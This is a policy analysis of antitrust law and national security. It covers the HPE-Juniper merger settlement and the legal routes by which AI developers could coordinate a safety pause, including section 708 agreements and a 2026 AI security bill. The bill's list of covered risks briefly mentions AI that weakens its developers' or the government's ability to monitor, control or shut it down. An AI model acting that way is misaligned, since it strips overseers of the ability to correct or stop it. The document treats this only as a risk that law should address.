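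Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the intelligence agencies had persuaded DOJ that the HPE-Juniper merger would help American business compete with Huawei. A source told Fortune (2025) that officials saw the combined company as a "bulwark" in markets where Huawei might otherwise dominate. A DOJ spokesperson largely confirmed this account in MLex's *HPE-Juniper resolution based on merits, considered national security concerns, US DOJ says* (2025), saying the intelligence community had raised security concerns directly with the department's leaders.

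It is harder to tell how much these concerns mattered. HPE had hired lobbyists with close ties to the administration, and the intelligence officials backed the merger after HPE had lobbied their agencies. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom DOJ fired after the settlement, said that political connections were deciding cases. But DOJ's antitrust staff may have advised against suing, so the department's leaders may have doubted the case for reasons unrelated to security.

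Under O'Keefe's test, the Huawei argument would probably have failed at trial because it was mainly about sales abroad, and DOJ's complaint was about prices and quality for American buyers. HPE had an alternative argument that a court could consider, which was that the merger would make it a stronger competitor to Cisco. However, the court cited precedents in which courts rejected this kind of reasoning too.

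The settlement required HPE to sell Instant On, a business aimed at smaller customers, and to license the source code of Juniper's AI software for managing networks. An expert for the states put Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1 percent. Twenty attorneys general objected that selling it was "totally irrelevant to this case". The American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group, answered the security argument by arguing that the merger would leave fewer companies in control of the country's technology supply.

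The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement with the government is in the public interest. DOJ had publicly defended the settlement partly on security grounds. But its lawyer described the judge's task as a narrow inquiry into competitive impact, according to a March hearing transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

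Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement on August 12, 2026, without weighing national security. The merger was presumptively illegal under the enforcers' guidelines. The guidelines measure concentration by adding the squares of the companies' market shares, and presume harm if a merger raises the total by more than 100 points in an already concentrated market. This merger raised it by at least 331. But the merged company's share was about 27 percent, below the 30 percent at which Supreme Court precedent presumes illegality, so DOJ might have lost at trial. DOJ could also have dropped the case if Pitts had refused to approve the settlement, and he concluded that weak remedies were better than none.

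He also found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with national security officials, but he did not reject the settlement over this because the states had since exposed them. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office complained that the threat of dismissal had forced the court to approve the settlement. Legal experts quoted in Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) questioned whether the law still had any practical effect. The states can still bring their own suit against the merger.

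### Firm size and competition with China

The idea that the United States needs large technology companies to compete with China is older than the HPE case. O'Keefe writes that by 2020 it was a common defense of big technology firms. Critics of those firms replied that a less concentrated industry would innovate more and give the military more suppliers to choose from. O'Keefe does not take a side.

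Past predictions that competition would damage security have held up poorly. When DOJ sought to break up AT&T, officials warned that a breakup would endanger the communications network. According to the OECD, later evidence shows that the breakup did not weaken the network's resilience or national security, and brought new companies and innovation into the industry. The Pentagon encouraged defense mergers after the Cold War but now considers concentration a risk. McLaughlin reports that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, which deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to five between 1980 and 2001.

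The launch industry's history partly supports both sides. The United Launch Alliance improved reliability, as the Pentagon had expected, but SpaceX later became a major launch supplier to NASA and the security agencies.

None of these industries is a close match for AI. AT&T was a national telephone monopoly, and defense contractors depend on one main customer. Large AI developers might be able to pay for research that smaller ones could not, but that alone does not justify a merger or an exclusionary practice. Antitrust law allows a company to grow large by making better products, so a company that wants to buy a competitor has to explain why growing on its own would not be enough.

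### AI mergers, partnerships and remedies

The OECD's analysis suggests how enforcers might handle such claims in AI. Under it, a merger's benefits would count only if the companies can verify them, could not achieve them without the merger and are likely to pass them on to consumers. A promise to beat China would fail this test. Two AI developers might have a stronger case if they showed that together they could train a better model at lower cost, provided they could not get the same result by renting more computing power.

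Pointing to Chinese competition may not help American AI developers. When Siemens and Alstom tried to merge their rail businesses in 2019, they pointed to large Chinese rivals. The European Commission found that those rivals were unlikely to win European signaling contracts soon, partly because security concerns made some buyers reluctant to choose them. By the same reasoning, American AI developers could not rely on competition from Chinese models that their customers would not or could not use. Arguing successfully that Chinese models are a security threat would weaken this defense further.

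The OECD recommends examining whether partnerships between cloud providers, model developers and other firms make them less independent, spread sensitive information or give them a shared interest in competing less. It adds that control of computing power, chips, data or energy by a few firms can also be a security problem. Nvidia's failed bid for Arm raised both competition and security concerns. The UK competition authority worried that Nvidia would restrict its rivals' access to Arm's chip designs, which it could examine as an ordinary competition problem, while the government opened a separate review on national security grounds.

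Security may matter most when enforcers design a remedy. If a court ordered a company to sell a sensitive AI business, foreign investment rules and security clearance requirements could rule out many buyers. The remaining buyers might be other large American technology companies, and a sale to one of them could create a new competition problem. The Italian energy company ENI faced a similar constraint when it agreed to sell its stakes in gas pipelines. The government considered one pipeline strategically important, and a state-controlled buyer took over some of the assets. That sale later raised doubts about the buyer's independence from ENI.

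Enforcers could instead let an AI company keep the business and require it to serve competitors fairly. South Korea did this in 2023 when it approved Hanwha's purchase of a naval shipbuilder on condition that the company treat rivals equally and keep their information separate. These terms avoid the need to find a buyer, but enforcers have to monitor them, and the company still has a reason to favor its own business.

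## Legal routes for safety agreements among AI developers

Developers want to know beforehand whether they can sign a pause agreement, so a security argument that might work in court is of little use to them. Suppose several companies agree that if one company's model fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, all of them will stop training similar models until someone finds a fix. They could seek protection through a professional code of ethics, a section 708 agreement (which the government approves under the Defense Production Act), guidance from the antitrust enforcers, or new legislation.

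None of the eleven cases in O'Keefe's history of antitrust enforcement involved competitors who agreed to hold back a product because it was dangerous, so the history does not assure AI developers that enforcers would tolerate safety agreements. In their 2024 memo, Bullock and colleagues cite the history only for the point that there is "significant historical precedent" for national security playing a role in antitrust decisions, and they add Qualcomm as a recent example.

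### Evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation

The most specific evidence concerns distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model to copy that model's abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

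Each developer sees only part of a distillation campaign, such as a few suspicious accounts, so developers would have to share information to detect it. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it.

Neither Meserole nor the article's authors are neutral. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from looser rules. The authors drafted a legislative proposal on this subject through the Law Reform Institute and advised the sponsors of the AI security bill introduced in July 2026. They disclose that the institute supports the bill.

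Meserole's account is still plausible. Every Forum member that builds leading models loses when someone copies those models, so rivalry explains their silence less well here than it would elsewhere. His testimony is good evidence that company lawyers are cautious, but it is weak evidence of what a court would decide, and exchanging evidence about suspicious accounts is unlikely to be illegal per se.

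It is also weak evidence about pauses, which would cost every participant revenue. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, called on all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow. Legal permission would not give them that confidence. The Just Security article calls antitrust a central obstacle to cooperation but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit it too.

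### Professional standards

A professional code would not require government action. In his self-regulation paper, O'Keefe suggests that a body like the American Medical Association could adopt an ethical standard forbidding its members to build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional rules that would otherwise be illegal per se.

O'Keefe draws three conditions for this treatment from the Court's opinions. A professional body must issue the standard. The standard must not directly affect prices or output. It must also try to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

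The pause in the example would have difficulty meeting each of the three requirements. A pact between OpenAI and Google is an agreement between businesses, so the engineers themselves would have to make the rule. They could perhaps argue that a ban on working on a model that has failed a weapons test governs how they do their jobs and affects output only indirectly. That argument is much weaker for a rule that also makes engineers at other companies stop work. The code might therefore cover the developer whose model failed, but probably not its competitors, whose promise to stop makes the pause coordinated.

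One market failure is that customers often can't tell whether a model is safe, and a standard could help them. But most of the people a biological weapon would harm are not customers.

A code that met all three conditions would at most qualify for review under the rule of reason. Its defenders would still have to win the case, and *Professional Engineers* prevents them from arguing that safety outweighs competition. O'Keefe claims only that there is a "colorable argument" for rule-of-reason treatment, meaning one plausible enough to put to a court, and does not argue that the code would be legal. The code would also be hard to enforce, since AI engineers do not need a license and could keep working after the professional body expelled them.

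### Section 708 agreements

Section 708 gives companies much stronger protection in exchange for government control. Bullock and colleagues suggest using it for several kinds of safety cooperation, including agreements to pause or to set how fast training runs grow.

Under the U.S. Code, the president must first determine that current conditions could directly threaten national defense or the programs that prepare for it. The president or a designated official can then consult companies and approve an agreement. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not serve the purpose, and publish that finding. Congress receives a copy of the agreement, which lasts five years unless the government renews it.

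The government stays involved afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that an official must call every meeting at which the companies make decisions, or approve it in advance. The companies must keep records and show them to antitrust enforcers on request.

In return, the companies get a defense against civil and criminal suits under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The defense covers suits by private plaintiffs, whom a friendly president cannot otherwise restrain. It is narrower than the immunity oil companies received in the 1950s, because in 1975 Congress replaced blanket immunity with a defense that companies have to raise in court.

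To use the defense, a company must prove that it complied with the Act and followed the terms of the agreement. The government must also have authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The Congressional Research Service says companies must also show that they did not act for the purpose of violating antitrust law. But the 1991 amendments, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, place that burden on the plaintiff. The difference would matter in a dispute over a pause, because companies would find it hard to prove that they never thought about the commercial benefits.

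The defense probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws. Subscribers who believed a developer had misled them about future models might still be able to sue.

It is less clear whether section 708 allows a pause. The section's heading refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and a pause would do the opposite. The operative text contained similar language until Congress deleted it in 2009, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*. So an agreement now only has to help provide for the national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. A pause prompted by concern about biological weapons would fit that definition better than one prompted by a general worry that AI is advancing too fast.

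A pause would still be an unusual use of the law. In March 2020, President Trump invoked section 708 so that companies could cooperate on medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency published a draft agreement more than seven weeks later. The agreement was meant to help companies make and distribute more supplies, and the oil exemption of the 1950s was also meant to maintain supply.

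The LawAI memo noted that the Defense Production Act would expire in September 2025. Congress let it lapse that October and has since renewed it for short periods. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs to December 11, 2026. It was part of a stopgap funding package that the president signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The lapse and renewals do not affect the antitrust defense, because the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists section 708 among four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act.

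The main obstacle is political, because a president would have to want the pause and be willing to supervise it. Antitrust enforcers also show little sign of enthusiasm, and Godoy's 2026 article describes the FTC's chair as suspicious of requests for AI antitrust exemptions.

### Agency guidance

DOJ and the FTC could act without the president or Congress by saying in advance how they would treat safety agreements. They did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned that exchanges with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

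For other kinds of cooperation, companies could consult the agencies' 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because, they said, the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, dissented.

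By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. Several comments, including those from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, asked for guidance on cooperation over AI security. The Trump administration had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had still not issued guidance on AI security when the Just Security article appeared, after the bill was introduced in July.

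Guidance works best when conduct is probably legal but companies are unsure, as with the exchange of cyber threat data in 2014. A coordinated pause is a harder case. Felstead wants new guidelines to describe when a pause could receive rule-of-reason treatment, but they would not bind the courts, which could still hold the agreement illegal per se in a suit by subscribers or a state attorney general. The agencies can also withdraw guidelines, as they did with those from 2000.

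Developers could instead ask DOJ for a business review, in which the department states its position on a specific proposal. The Just Security article argues that this often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent risk. The delay matters less for the pause in the example, because the companies could submit the whole scheme before any model failed a test. But a favorable answer would still leave them exposed to the same private and state suits.

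### Legislation

Congress can protect companies from those suits, as it did for cybersecurity 20 months after the 2014 statement. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Just Security article acknowledges that this may not have greatly changed what was legal, but argues that it made the law much clearer.

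The 2015 law covers information and assistance but not agreements to delay a product, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead thinks its wording might cover some exchanges of AI safety research. The older National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research rule-of-reason treatment and limits damages, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary restrictions linked to a specific danger.

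The protection in the 2015 law is also temporary. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the stopgap package extended it only to December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has repeatedly resisted renewing it without changes. If a developer relied on a similar law for a long pause, the exemption could expire before the pause ended.

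#### The 2026 AI security bill

On July 23, 2026, a bipartisan group in both chambers introduced the first of these proposals that names delays explicitly. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt cooperation on six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
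- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security, public health or public safety.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI systems in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes.
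- AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes, or that serves one of the four countries.

Companies could share information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI. The pause in the example would qualify because it responds to a danger of biological weapons. Before starting, the companies would have to send DOJ a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need DOJ's approval or have to wait for an answer.

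If someone sued, the companies would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of the action. The exemption would apply in both private and government suits. It would also cover state antitrust law to the extent that state law is consistent with federal law.

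The burden of proof is an important safeguard, but it could make developers reluctant to rely on the exemption. Even if their fears are sincere, a pause saves developers the money they would have spent trying to outspend one another, so a plaintiff could look for emails in which executives welcomed the savings. The companies might not learn whether they were protected until years after the pause. A section 708 agreement takes longer to arrange, but the companies would know from the start that the government had approved it.

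DOJ could also ask a court to stop a pause. It would win if the agreement violated antitrust law and the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even a sincere pause would lose its protection from an injunction if DOJ showed that the pause was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. DOJ might argue that an American pause would let Chinese developers take the lead.

The Just Security article concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, which seems too confident. The notices would be secret, and DOJ could use them only to seek injunctions, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why several companies had delayed their products at once. By contrast, the government has to publish its findings on a section 708 agreement. The bill's provision on sharing information rules out price fixing, dividing markets and boycotts, but the bill does not repeat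 these exclusions for agreements to delay. A court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to catch a pause that was really a division of the market.

Felstead accepts that agreements among competitors deserve suspicion under antitrust law. He supports a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions that keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion. The bill's list of risks is fairly narrow, since a general wish to slow the industry would not qualify. However, the provision on self-improving AI could cover the kind of pause Anthropic has discussed if the developers showed a substantial risk of one of the other harms.

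*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. The Senate version was before the Judiciary Committee in late July, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version, but no action after its introduction. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

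An American exemption would not protect developers from foreign antitrust law. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped.

Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law in which Congress requires developers to stop work whenever a model crosses a defined danger threshold. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring with one another. American developers would also not have to trust their American competitors to keep a voluntary promise. Felstead thinks such a law is the least likely option in the near term.
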